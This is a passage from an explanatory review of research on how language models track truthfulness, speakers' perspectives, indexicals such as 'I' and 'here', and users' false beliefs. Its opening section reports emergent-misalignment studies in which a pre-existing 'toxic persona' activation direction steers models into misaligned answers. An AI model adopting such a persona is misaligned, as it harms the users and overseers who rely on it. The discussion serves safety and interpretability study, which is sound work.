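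Other evidence suggests that the persona exists before the fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a "toxic persona" feature in a model's activations that could be used to steer the model towards or away from misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a set of persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

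*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such features to web pages, many of them stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on requests and replies based on the same content did. Perhaps a model can be trained on stories about villains without acting like one, as long as the villains' lines aren't in the assistant's replies. All these studies measured harmful behaviour rather than truthfulness alone, so they support the persona hypothesis only indirectly.

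### An arithmetic of honest and dishonest agents

To test the second part of the hypothesis, Joshi and colleagues needed to control the training text. They invented arithmetic operators with two interpretations each and chose at random which one counted as true. For example, the true answer for an operator applied to 3 and 2 might be 5, by addition, and the false answer 1, by subtraction. Every equation began with the name of the agent who had written it. A truthful agent used the true interpretation at least 80% of the time, and an untruthful one at most 20%.

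Researchers trained small models on equations by seven agents. Agents A, B and C used all four operators, while agent G used only the first three, nearly always truthfully. The researchers then tested what the models would predict for G on the fourth operator.

| Operator | A, B, C with a truthful group | A, B, C without one | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true, true, false | true, false, false | true |
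| 2 | true, true, false | true, false, true | true |
| 3 | true, true, false | false, true, false | true |
| 4 | true, true, false | false, true, true | to be predicted |

When A and B formed a truthful group, the model predicted that G would be truthful on the fourth operator too. Without such a group, it predicted that G would be wrong. In that case, the agent most like G was A, who agreed with G on two operators but was wrong on the fourth. The training data included the true interpretation of every operator in both cases, but in the second case no common feature connected them.

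In an experiment left out of the published version of their paper, Joshi and colleagues (2023) looked at how the model arrives at its answer. They trained one probe to read off the true answer to an equation and another to read off the false one, just before the model replied. Whichever agent was named, the probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79%, far more often than answers to an unrelated operation could be recovered. The model seems to have worked out both answers and then picked the one that suited the agent. If large models do this too, making one more truthful may only require changing which answer it picks.

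The researchers chose the true interpretations at random, so "true" in this experiment means little more than "what A and B say". The model learned who agrees with whom. That can lead to the truth if honest sources agree with each other more than dishonest ones do, but a group that shares a false belief would look the same to the model. The names also made the task easier, because a model reading real text usually has to work out what kind of author wrote it.

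### Style and track record

Models use writing style as one clue to which text to believe. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of a thousand invented people. When a newspaper-style text and a novel-style text gave different facts about the same person, the model preferred the newspaper-style version 64% of the time. It preferred correctly spelled text to misspelled text 60% of the time. The researchers then invented newspapers whose reports agreed with other texts to varying degrees, and the model came to prefer the ones that agreed with the majority.

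A model can also learn which sources to trust from their record. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements about which famous person an alias stood for. Each statement carried one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and statements with the other never did. They then trained the model on new tagged statements, this time without any questions and answers to check them against. When it later answered questions about the new aliases, it relied more on the statements with the reliable tag.

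This is close to what Ivo's teacher does when she remembers his earlier excuses. The differences were small, though, and the researchers couldn't explain one result that doesn't fit. When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on statements with a tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag.

### True sentences near other true sentences

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) shows that a model can learn to separate true from false without stylistic cues. The paper starts from the idea that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore better predict the second.

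In their simplest setting, each training text has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and there are very many possible attributes. A model that ignores the first pair can do no better than give "British" a probability of about 80% every time. A model that checks the first pair can give it nearly 100% after "Paris" and almost nothing after "Tokyo". The average saving per prediction is the binary entropy of ρ:

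H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

For ρ = 0.8, this is about 0.72 bits. It peaks at one bit when true and false texts are equally common, and drops to 0.08 bits when 99% of texts are true.

The small model checks a statement by retrieving the attribute it has memorized for the subject and comparing it with the one in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel out, leaving a list of numbers whose overall size is smaller than if they differ. The next step in the network rescales every list to the same size, which makes the model more confident in its own knowledge after a true statement than after a false one and lets a linear probe tell the two apart.

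With 99% of texts true, the model memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training but began to separate true from false only after about 7,500. It never learned to separate them when every text was true. "True" again means most common in the training text, in this case the most frequent attribute for a subject.

Ravfogel and colleagues checked whether real texts cluster like this, using news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly didn't. Two events from the same article were both marked as not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weaker support than it seems, because an accurate article can also report an event that didn't happen, such as a merger that fell through.

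Their test on Llama 3 8B is more convincing. The model completed sentences about which language a person speaks, and the correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations along a truth direction, towards those typical of true statements, made the correct answer more probable again. The researchers claim only that the large model shows the behaviour their account predicts, not that it works like the small one.

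### One sentence with nothing around it

Suppose a model reads "The dog ate my homework" with no speaker and no other text. Neither account was designed for this case, but each suggests what should happen.

According to the persona account, the model must infer who the author is from the sentence alone. The wording suggests a schoolchild making an excuse, or someone joking about that excuse. If the claim were worded "On Tuesday evening our dog destroyed my coursework", the more formal style might make the model treat it as more reliable, although there would be no better evidence that the dog did it.

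On Ravfogel and colleagues' account, style doesn't have to matter. The model can compare "The capital of France is Tokyo" with what it has memorized, but it has memorized nothing about an unknown pupil's homework, and no neighbouring sentence indicates whether the text is truthful. The model should be left with its general expectations about dogs and homework. Putting two obvious falsehoods before the excuse should make it less credible.

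Both accounts can explain the effect of the falsehoods, since a model could also take them as signs of an untruthful author. Ravfogel and colleagues say their idea is closely related to the persona hypothesis, and a model may well use both kinds of clue. To tell the accounts apart, an experiment would have to vary the style while keeping the neighbouring sentences the same, and then do the reverse.

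General expectations can mislead too. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether models follow what is true or what sounds true. The prompt contained obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and the test used surprising ones, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than its year". During pre-training, models switched back and forth between going by what is true and going by what sounds true. A model that goes by what sounds true would reject Ivo's excuse even on the rare occasion when the dog had eaten his homework.

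### When people call a false statement true

People also don't always go by the facts when they judge whether a speaker's statement is true. In *Truth and Perspective*, Ricciardi and Reuter gave each participant one of two short stories. In one, Maria says "Tom is at the party" because Tom told her he would be there, but he has changed his plans. Each participant then answered one of six versions of a question about whether the speaker's statement was true. The results cover both stories and the 435 people who passed the control questions, including one about whether Tom was at the party.

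| Question | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| Did Maria speak in a true way about the subject matter? | 90% |
| Has Maria said the truth? | 74% |
| Is Maria's answer true? | 41% |
| Is it true what Maria said? | 40% |
| Is the statement enclosed within quotation marks true? | 17% |
| Is it true that Tom is at the party? | 3% |

People said "yes" more often the more the question was about Maria. About 76% of those who said "yes" reported taking the speaker's perspective, compared with 16% of those who said "no". Ricciardi and Reuter consider four explanations. "True" may have a second meaning, roughly "justified by what the speaker knew", or it may have a single meaning that always depends on somebody's perspective. People may also add "as far as she knew" out of charity towards an honest speaker, or they may answer as if asked whether she was truthful. The experiment doesn't show which explanation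 is right.

Ivo's mother could easily be in Maria's position. If Ivo lied to her and she repeated his story in good faith, many people would probably say that she told the truth, though almost nobody would say that the dog ate the homework. Joshi and colleagues define truthfulness by the facts rather than the speaker's honesty, so her statement would count as untruthful. A model asked "Is what his mother said true?" could answer about the mother's honesty, so anyone who wants to know about the homework should ask whether the dog ate it.

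## "Peter says that I am smart" and working out whom "I" and "here" refer to

Ivo's teacher knew at once whom "my" referred to. Reported speech makes this harder because it involves two speakers. Suppose Ana says, "Peter says that I am smart." Her sentence is true if Peter has called Ana smart. If she says, "Peter says, 'I am smart'", it is true if Peter has called himself smart. In both cases, Ana is only reporting what Peter said, and he may be wrong.

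What Kaplan calls the character of "I", the rule that it refers to the speaker, is the same in both sentences. The quotation marks present Peter's own words, so "I" refers to Peter instead of Ana. Quotation also changes what other indexicals refer to. If Ana says, "When we were in Atlanta, Peter said, 'I was born here'", she is reporting that Peter said he was born in Atlanta, wherever she is now.

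On the standard view of English, nothing else about the situation affects whom "I" refers to. Even if Peter is so arrogant that he would hardly praise anyone but himself, "Peter says that I am smart" is still about Ana. Pronouns like "he" work differently. In "John told Bill that he should get promoted", "he" probably means Bill if John is a supportive colleague and John if he is a jealous one. A good reader therefore has to consider plausibility when interpreting "he" but ignore it when interpreting "I".

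### Sixteen hundred questions about four words

Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025), in *Un-considering Contextual Information*, tested whether language models can do this, using 100 sentences for each of the words "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". Each sentence appeared with and without quotation marks, and after two stories, one suggesting the right reading and the other the wrong one. The table gives a shortened example for each word, without quotation marks.

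| Speaker and setting | Final sentence | From the actual speaker's standpoint | From the reported speaker's standpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen | Adam says that I will get good grades | Stephen will | Adam will |
| Jerry, talking to "Ryan" | Dylan told Samuel that Gregory saw you | Gregory saw Ryan | Gregory saw Samuel |
| Lisa, in Denver | In Milwaukee, Deborah said that Jennifer wanted to attend a conference here | in Denver | in Milwaukee |
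| Albert | Last summer, Donald said that Carl would have a visa appointment tomorrow | still to come | already past |

According to the researchers' answer key, the third column is correct without quotation marks and the fourth is correct with them. In one story about Stephen, Adam always encourages him. In the other, Adam gets the best results in the class and brags about it. The model then had to say who would get good grades, answering only "Stephen" or "Adam".

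The four models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, were among the best available in 2024. Without quotation marks, they interpreted "I" correctly 99% of the time on average, whichever story came first. With quotation marks, GPT-4o and Gemini averaged more than 94% and Claude 89%. DeepSeek V3 reached 78% at best, and 17% when the story was misleading. After reading that Adam encourages Stephen, DeepSeek usually took Adam's "I will get good grades" to be about Stephen.

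### "Here" follows the story

The models did much worse on "here". For sentences without quotation marks, the paper reports accuracies above 96% after one kind of story and below 2% after the other. Taken literally, these figures would mean that the models did best when the story misled them, which contradicts the paper's description. The figures make sense if they are the share of answers that named the wrong city. Lisa was sitting in a café in Denver in both cases, and the models would then have answered "Milwaukee" more than 96% of the time when the story suggested Milwaukee and less than 2% of the time when it suggested Denver.

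With quotation marks, the story had less influence. DeepSeek V3 was right more than 97% of the time, while GPT-4o's accuracy was as low as 37%. DeepSeek was the best model on quoted "here" but the worst on quoted "I", so these models didn't apply one general rule for quotation marks.

Oğuz and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a user in Los Angeles who says "here" and gets advice to visit Central Park and the Statue of Liberty. The user's request may have been clear, but the model answered as if the user were in New York.

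### Which day is "tomorrow"?

According to the paper, the models almost always interpreted "tomorrow" from the actual speaker's standpoint, regardless of the story or the quotation marks. Claude and Gemini did so in 100% of cases, GPT-4o in 94% and DeepSeek in 83%. On that reading, Carl's appointment would still be to come, even when Donald's words from last summer were in quotation marks.

There is reason to doubt this, because the sample questions printed in the paper mislabel the two options for "tomorrow". By the paper's definition, "did it in the past" is the reported speaker's reading, but the samples label it as the actual speaker's. If the scoring used the same labels, the models nearly always said that the appointment was over, which would make them nearly perfect on the quoted sentences, where the paper reports that they failed. This explanation seems more plausible, because it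 is hard to see why four capable models would all place an appointment announced last summer in the future.

The samples for "you" have the same problem. The paper reports that Gemini was right 92% of the time without quotation marks and that quotation marks made every model worse. With the labels corrected, Gemini would have been right 8% of the time, and quotation marks would have helped. The "you" questions are also unusual because each story begins with a sentence like "I will call you Ryan", so the model has to accept an invented name for the person addressed before it can give the right answer.

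The answer key for "tomorrow" is open to dispute. In *Tomorrow isn't always a day away*, Anderson showed people three-panel comics. In one, Kate promises Kevin that she will water his plants the next day, but doesn't. One caption for the last panel says that Kevin is angry because Kate said that she would water his plants "tomorrow", which makes sense only if "tomorrow" means the day after her promise. The 72 participants included in the analysis rated such captions 5.3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. The same captions averaged 6.4 with "the next day" and 2.9 with the name of the wrong day. A small group rejected this use of "tomorrow", but most participants accepted it.

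In a second experiment, the person who had broken the promise told the story, as in "I said that I would clean the fridge tomorrow". The average rating was 5.6. In the example, "I" refers to the person speaking now, but "tomorrow" means the day after an earlier conversation. English speakers evidently don't treat all indexicals alike, so a model that treats "I" and "tomorrow" differently isn't necessarily making a mistake.

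Anderson concludes that "tomorrow" can follow any perspective that is prominent enough in the conversation. The philosopher Wayne Davis argues that even "I" and "here" can take on other referents in English reports. If he is right, people may also accept some of the answers about "here" that were counted as wrong. Oğuz and colleagues didn't put their questions to people, so we don't know how many would have answered "Milwaukee".

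### When "I" can mean Burak

The standard English rule clearly does not hold in some languages. In Korean, if someone says on 8 January that Mary announced a week ago who would leave "tomorrow", the word can mean either 2 January or 9 January. Linguists call it indexical shift when an indexical takes its referent from the reported conversation without quotation marks. It also occurs in Amharic, Uyghur and Turkish, among other languages.

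Turkish lets "I" shift to the person whose thoughts are being reported, but only in some constructions. A sentence built roughly like "Burak thinks I graduated" can mean that Burak thinks the speaker graduated or that he thinks he himself did. Listeners use context to decide. If the speaker turns the inner verb into a noun, as in "Burak believes in my having graduated", "I" can refer only to the speaker. The Turkish word for "tomorrow" can also shift, but the word for "here" can't.

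Oğuz, Ciftci and Bakman (2024), in *Do LLMs Recognize me, When I is not me*, tested five models on this with 156 questions in Turkish. As in the later English study, each sentence came with two stories suggesting different readings. In the construction that allows shift, the correct answer depended on the story, while in the other it was always the speaker.

| Model | Shift allowed | Shift not allowed | Average |
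|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 55% | 72% |
| Cohere Aya | 75% | 76% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 53% | 57% |
| Trendyol-LLM | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Turkcell-LLM | 57% | 9% | 33% |

The speaker was the right answer to three quarters of the questions, so always answering "the speaker" would have scored 75%, more than GPT-4 did. The construction made no significant difference to any model's choices. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Aya mainly chose whichever referent best fit the story, which works when shift is possible but not when the grammar rules it out. The English-language models made the same mistake with "here". In both cases, the models seem to have interpreted an indexical as if it were "he", by choosing the most plausible referent.

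The results for English "I" were near-perfect, and the Turkish results may be worse partly because the models had seen much less Turkish text. The Turkish sentences also left out the word for "I", as Turkish usually allows, so only the verb ending showed that the subject was first person. The two studies tested different models and used different prompts, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of language alone.

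### How much the English results can support

GPT-4o wrote the English stories and questions and was also one of the models tested. The researchers checked a random quarter of the questions for grammar, quotation marks and whether each story suggested the intended reading. That check might not catch labels swapped in the scoring. With only two options, a model couldn't mark a sentence as unclear, and because it was told not to explain, it couldn't reason in its answer.

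A study of related words suggests that such reasoning helps. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed people and seven models a boy and a girl on opposite sides of a table with objects on it. The people and models took the role of one child and chose which of four messages that child would say. The messages combined "I prefer" or "You prefer" with "mine" or "yours" in one task, and with "this one" or "that one" in another.

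| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "mine" or "yours" | 93% | 85.7% (Llama 4 Scout) |
| "this one" or "that one" | 83% | 70.2% (GPT-4o) |

The three strongest models scored close to people on "mine" and "yours" when the researchers told them to reason step by step and consider who was speaking, who had the preference and who owned the object. Similar instructions barely helped with "this one" and "that one", where the models also had to judge which object was near the speaker. Most of that small improvement came from choosing correctly between "I" and "you". A human baseline matters here because people got about one in six of the "this" and "that" questions wrong.

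The models of 2024 almost always correctly identified whom an unquoted English "I" referred to, even when the story suggested someone else, and three of the four also did well with a quoted "I". It is therefore too sweeping to say that language models struggle with pronouns. The models were much weaker on "here" and on the Turkish rule, and the results for "you" and "tomorrow" are too uncertain to support a conclusion.

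The English study also looked only at answers, so it can't explain why a model would handle "I" so much better than "here". Some research on the inside of models comes close to this question. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the part of the activations that marks a message as the model's own, the rate at which models said they had written the message fell to at most 7% in all seven setups tested. Adding that part to a user's message led models to claim the message as theirs, though the size of the effect varied widely. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) examines how models keep using the right pronoun for a person mentioned in a text. Neither study covers an "I" inside quotation marks, where the model has to identify a speaker within the message other than its author.

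### Tests from 2026

The models in the English study are several generations old. Current models often reason at length before answering and may well get most of these questions right. Tests published in 2026 suggest that the remaining problems have less to do with the rule for "I" than with the information needed to apply it.

*Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) tested one such problem, space, by comparing five models with English and Chinese speakers on words like "this" and "that". The models failed to handle the contrast between near and far. They also showed no difference between the two languages, although the English and Chinese speakers differed from each other.

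Another is recognizing the speaker by voice. In a written chat, markers show which message came from the user, but a speech model in a family kitchen may hear "I can't eat nuts" from one person and "What can't I eat?" from another. To answer the question correctly, it has to detect that the voice has changed. *VoxPrivacy* (2026) found that most speech models could answer one person's question about a simple fact that another person had stated. But when the researchers varied whether the speaker changed between turns, openly available models made disproportionately many errors after a change. The researchers suggest that the training data may consist largely of conversations with a single speaker.

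*HEAR Who Said What* (2026) found that Qwen3 speech models did little better than guessing even on simple tasks that depend on who said what, such as "What Do You Like?". Training a model to use the differences between voices improved its results on tasks that weren't in its training, including some with recordings of real people.

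## "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" and false beliefs in the first person

Nadia tells a chat assistant, "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis." She then asks, "Do I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis?" In both sentences, "I" clearly refers to Nadia. The correct answer is yes, even though cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis. Many language models have answered no to questions like this one.

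### Why the answer is yes

"I believe that p", where p is any claim, is a statement about the speaker. When Nadia says it, its truth depends on what she thinks, not on what happens to her joints. A medical study could show that her belief is false, but it couldn't show that she doesn't hold it. The assistant's evidence that she holds it is her own word, and people usually know what they believe. She could be lying, but nothing in her message suggests it.

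Unlike "believe", "know" is what linguists call a factive verb, because nobody can know something that is false. If Nadia says, "I know that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis," her statement is false however sure she is. People do use the word loosely, as when someone who caught the train says, "I just knew we'd miss it," but they would hardly insist that they had really known.

In conversation, "I believe" is often a cautious way of making a claim about the world. If a colleague asks Nadia when the meeting starts and she says, "I believe it starts at noon," she is telling him about the meeting, and he could sensibly reply, "No, at one." Telling her that knuckle-cracking is harmless may likewise be a good response to her first sentence, but it doesn't answer her question about what she believes.

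### Thirteen questions about a thousand sentences

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that tests how models handle belief, knowledge and fact. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, describes how the researchers built it. They collected 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, including history, mathematics and medicine. Half were facts confirmed by sources such as Britannica and NASA, and the other half were the same facts with a key detail changed to make them false. They then put each sentence into thirteen question templates, producing 13,000 questions that a model answers with "Yes", "No" or "Undeterminable".

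The table gives the six templates that matter most here, with the answers that Suzgun and colleagues accept.

| Question | If p is true | If p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true that p? | yes | no or undeterminable |
| I believe that p. Is it true that p? | yes | no or undeterminable |
| I know that p. Is it true that p? | yes | no fixed answer |
| I believe that p. Do I believe that p? | yes | yes |
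| I believe that p. Do I really believe that p? | yes or undeterminable | yes or undeterminable |
| James believes that p. Does James believe that p? | yes | yes |

The "know" question has no fixed answer when p is false because the prompt contradicts the facts. A model that accepted the user's claim would answer yes, and one that relied on what it learned in training would answer no. The other seven templates include a bare assertion of p, the same belief question about Mary, cases where James and Mary disagree, and nested claims such as "James knows that Mary knows that p".

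### The user's false beliefs, and James's

The 2024 preprint covered 15 models. On average, they confirmed that the user held a stated belief 92.1% of the time when the belief was true but only 54.4% of the time when it was false. When the false belief was James's or Mary's, they confirmed that he or she held it 80.7% of the time. Suzgun and colleagues include Nadia's sentence about knuckles among their examples of beliefs that models sometimes failed to confirm.

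The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covered 24 models. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of the user's true beliefs and 64.4% of the false ones. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, confirmed over 90% of the true beliefs and 14.4% of the false ones. According to Dolan, GPT-4o and the models released after it averaged 62.6% on first-person false beliefs and 95% on third-person false beliefs.

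The publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), compares these models with older ones. It gives the drop in accuracy from true beliefs to false ones:

| Models | "I believe that p" | "Mary believes that p" |
|---|---|---|
| Released before GPT-4o | 38.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o and later | 34.3% | 1.6% |

The newer models had almost stopped making the mistake about Mary, but they made it about the user nearly as often as before.

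### Inability or habit?

The title of the journal version says that language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact. James Zou, its senior author, says in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* that models lack a complete or consistent mental model of the user. In his example, a user tells ChatGPT that people use only 10% of their brains, then asks it what fraction the user believes people use. ChatGPT asks for clarification and explains that the idea is a myth instead of answering "10%".

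But the models may be able to tell belief from fact and still correct the user by default. Two outside experts describe the failure roughly this way in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*. Josep Curto speaks of default "fact-checking", and Carlos Carrasco-Farré of a "premature fact check". Carrasco-Farré would like a model to register the speaker's belief first and then, if appropriate, verify it. The model would then tell Nadia that she has said she believes this, but that it isn't true. Suzgun and colleagues also suspect a "corrective" bias, which they attribute to training that prioritizes accuracy and helpfulness.

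KaBLE's own results favour habit as the explanation, at least for the newer models. A model that couldn't separate belief from fact should also fail with Mary's false beliefs, and a model that misunderstood "I" should also fail with the user's true beliefs, but neither failure is common.

The size of the drop also fits this explanation. The newer models that Nature Asia reports on correctly judged 91.1% of true sentences and 91.5% of false ones. If a model with this accuracy always answered "Is it true that p?" when the user asked "Do I believe that p?", it would confirm about 91% of true beliefs and 8.5% of false ones, which is close to DeepSeek R1's scores. GPT-4o's score of 64.4% on false beliefs is what we would expect if it answered the wrong question about 39% of the time.

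A habit of correcting would also explain why models do better on questions about what James or Mary believes. Post-training rewards replies that help the user, and a user with a false belief is better off knowing the truth. James isn't part of the conversation, so correcting him helps nobody. This explanation is plausible, but the KaBLE scores can't confirm it because they don't show why a model answered no.

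When the question changed from "Do I believe that p?" to "Do I really believe that p?", Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6%. Dolan takes this as a sign that models may rely on superficial patterns. But people also say "Do I really believe that?" when they have begun to doubt something, so a listener might reasonably hear it as a different question.

### Telling a model not to check the facts

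If the problem is a habit, an instruction might suppress it. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested this on ten open models, using KaBLE's first-person belief question. Some prompts included a reminder that the model's job was to answer the question about the user's stated belief, not to fact-check. The table shows results for seven of the models with the verb "believe".

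| Model | True beliefs confirmed | False beliefs confirmed | False beliefs, told not to fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

A one-sentence instruction raised Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B from 33% to 96%, so the model must have been able to do the task all along. The smallest Llama confirmed fewer than half of even the true beliefs, and the instruction brought it only to 66% on the false ones, so it may lack the ability.

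The reminder also tells the model what the question is about, which could have helped by itself. But Nguyen and Salim also tried an instruction that required fact-checking and mentioned the user's stated belief in the same words. Averaged over all ten models and the expressions "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy on false claims was 48.3% with no instruction, 37.2% with the instruction to check facts and 80.7% with the instruction not to check them. The difference between the last two figures must come mainly from the fact-checking.

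The models' written reasoning supports this. In a sample of 9,000 answers, about 43% checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, the answers that did were right 25.1% of the time, and the others 75.8%. One user "supposed" that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B began, "The question asks if the statement within it is true," listed the errors and answered no. The model answered a different question, which isn't quite the same as understanding the user's question and correcting the user anyway. This is why Nguyen and Salim call the problem "task confusion".

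They also tried 18 ways of expressing a belief. For "I believe", accuracy was 28 points higher on true claims than on false ones, and for "I am certain", the gap was 49 points. The five largest models did well on false claims when the user was up to 80% confident, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points when the user was "100% confident". This makes sense if models are more likely to correct people who sound surer.

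For "I seriously doubt", the gap was reversed, and the models did 14 points worse on true claims than on false ones. A model that was fact-checking the claim would make this mistake. If the user doubts something true, checking the claim suggests that the doubt is misplaced, which would lead the model to answer no.

The largest gap, 50 points, was for "I vaguely remember", which expresses little confidence. The answer key is questionable here because "remember" is usually factive too, since nobody can remember something that never happened. If a user says they vaguely remember that Urban III called the First Crusade, "No, you don't" is at least a defensible answer, although Nguyen and Salim count it as wrong.

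Their last experiment changed the models' attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it produces a new one. Nine of the ten models attended more to a false claim when they answered incorrectly than when they answered correctly. Reducing this attention raised how often Llama 3.1 8B confirmed that the speaker held a false belief from 59% to 71%, and barely affected how well it judged whether the same claims were true. None of the other nine models improved by more than about one point, so the instruction is much better evidence for the habit than the attention result.

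Nguyen and Salim didn't repeat the experiment with James and Mary. If habit explains why models do worse with the user's beliefs, an instruction to check the facts should hurt first-person answers more than third-person ones. They didn't ask people the questions either. Hardly anyone asks a listener to confirm a belief they have just stated, and some people might also assume that Nadia wanted to know about arthritis.

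### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

A sentence that denies a belief can also test what models understand about speakers. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true, because it often rains without people knowing. Yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because saying that it is raining presents the speaker as believing that it is. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox. A model that assessed only whether the sentence could be true would not detect the problem.

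Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, sentences of this kind based on 200 claims. The models were most likely to say that ordinary sentences made sense, less likely to say so of these sentences, and least likely to say so of outright contradictions such as "It is raining, but it isn't". People rank the three kinds in the same order, and so did every model except Haiku with reasoning switched on.

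The researchers then changed the frame so that a pupil called Robin has to read a line from a worksheet aloud and add a comment. Robin reads, "The side gate is closed," and adds, "but I don't believe that." This makes sense because reading a line aloud doesn't assert it. With reasoning, the share of these sentences that the models accepted rose by 53 points, compared with 6 for ordinary sentences. Without reasoning, the increases were 40 and 15 points. The models therefore took into account whether Robin had asserted the first half, which is a separate question from whether the gate was closed.

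The models may have done so by applying a rule they had read about. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning. Zheng and colleagues also asked the models what they would say in a given state of belief and, separately, what state of belief a speaker of the paradoxical sentence could be in. The two sets of answers didn't match. Even so, a model that knows this rule has some grasp of the difference between a claim and the speaker's belief in it, so it is less likely to be completely unable to separate the two.

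### One place for the value, another for whose view it is

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked inside models for the separation between belief and reality. They used short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

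Steele and colleagues transplanted part of one text's activations into another's. Suppose a model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue, and the researchers replace a small part of its activations with the corresponding part from a text in which the believed colour is red. If the model then answers "red", that part must have carried the colour. The researchers used training to find the few directions in activation space where this swap worked best, and called these directions the value slot.

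The slot holds a colour, such as "blue", without marking it as the real colour or the one Anna believes. Directions that the researchers had found using only questions about beliefs changed the answers about reality 87% to 95% as strongly.

The model makes that choice at the end of the question, in a part that Steele and colleagues call a router. To find it, they took activations from a text about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour, and inserted them at the end of a question about the cup. In every case, the model's answer switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was. If the activations had carried a colour, the model should have answered with the colour of the other object. A separate router switched answers from belief to reality. Using the wrong router had at most 28% of the effect.

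Removing a router showed that the models normally depend on it. In OLMo 2 7B, accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero without the belief router, and accuracy on reality questions fell from 100% to 2% without the reality router. Removing random directions made almost no difference.

In one of the models, however, a linear probe on the colour word distinguished with perfect accuracy between words from the sentence about Anna's belief and words from the one about reality. But the part of the activations that controlled the answer didn't depend on this distinction. A probe can therefore find a distinction in one part of the activations when a different part determines the answer.

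### What changes between three and seven billion parameters

Model size made a large difference. In a related task, Carol sees Anna paint a cup blue but doesn't see Ben paint it red, and the model has to say what colour Carol thinks it is. Models with about three billion parameters from three families failed, while models with seven billion from three families solved it. Qwen2.5-3B scored 87%, but its accuracy varied by 28 points depending on who painted last, so it was partly repeating the last colour mentioned. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, studied 41 open models and also found that larger ones respond more to what a character could know.

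Some of the difference comes from how researchers ask. After four worked examples, Qwen2.5-3B also scored 87% on the Carol task, this time regardless of order. But the examples didn't help it distinguish a stated belief from a stated reality.

These results are evidence that models with about seven billion parameters or more have some means of separating belief from fact. They also suggest why a model may get Nadia's question wrong. When Steele and colleagues gave models the incomplete sentence "The cup is", which mentions neither Anna nor reality, the models usually completed it with the real colour. A similar default could make a model answer about arthritis instead of about Nadia's belief. But the experiments never used "I believe", and the prompt gave the cup's real colour, whereas models learn about arthritis in training. Nobody has yet examined the routers while a model answers KaBLE's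 questions.

### Attention heads for belief and for reality

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, came closer to KaBLE by testing false beliefs that contradict facts models learn in training. Mechanist is a system of AI agents that plans and runs experiments on other models. In one example, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles, but it is held in New Jersey. The model has to complete either "James thinks the final is held in" or "In reality, the final is held in".

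The system looked for attention heads that mattered for one question but not the other, then switched them off. Attention heads are the units in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The table gives the results for Pythia-1B, a base model with about a billion parameters.

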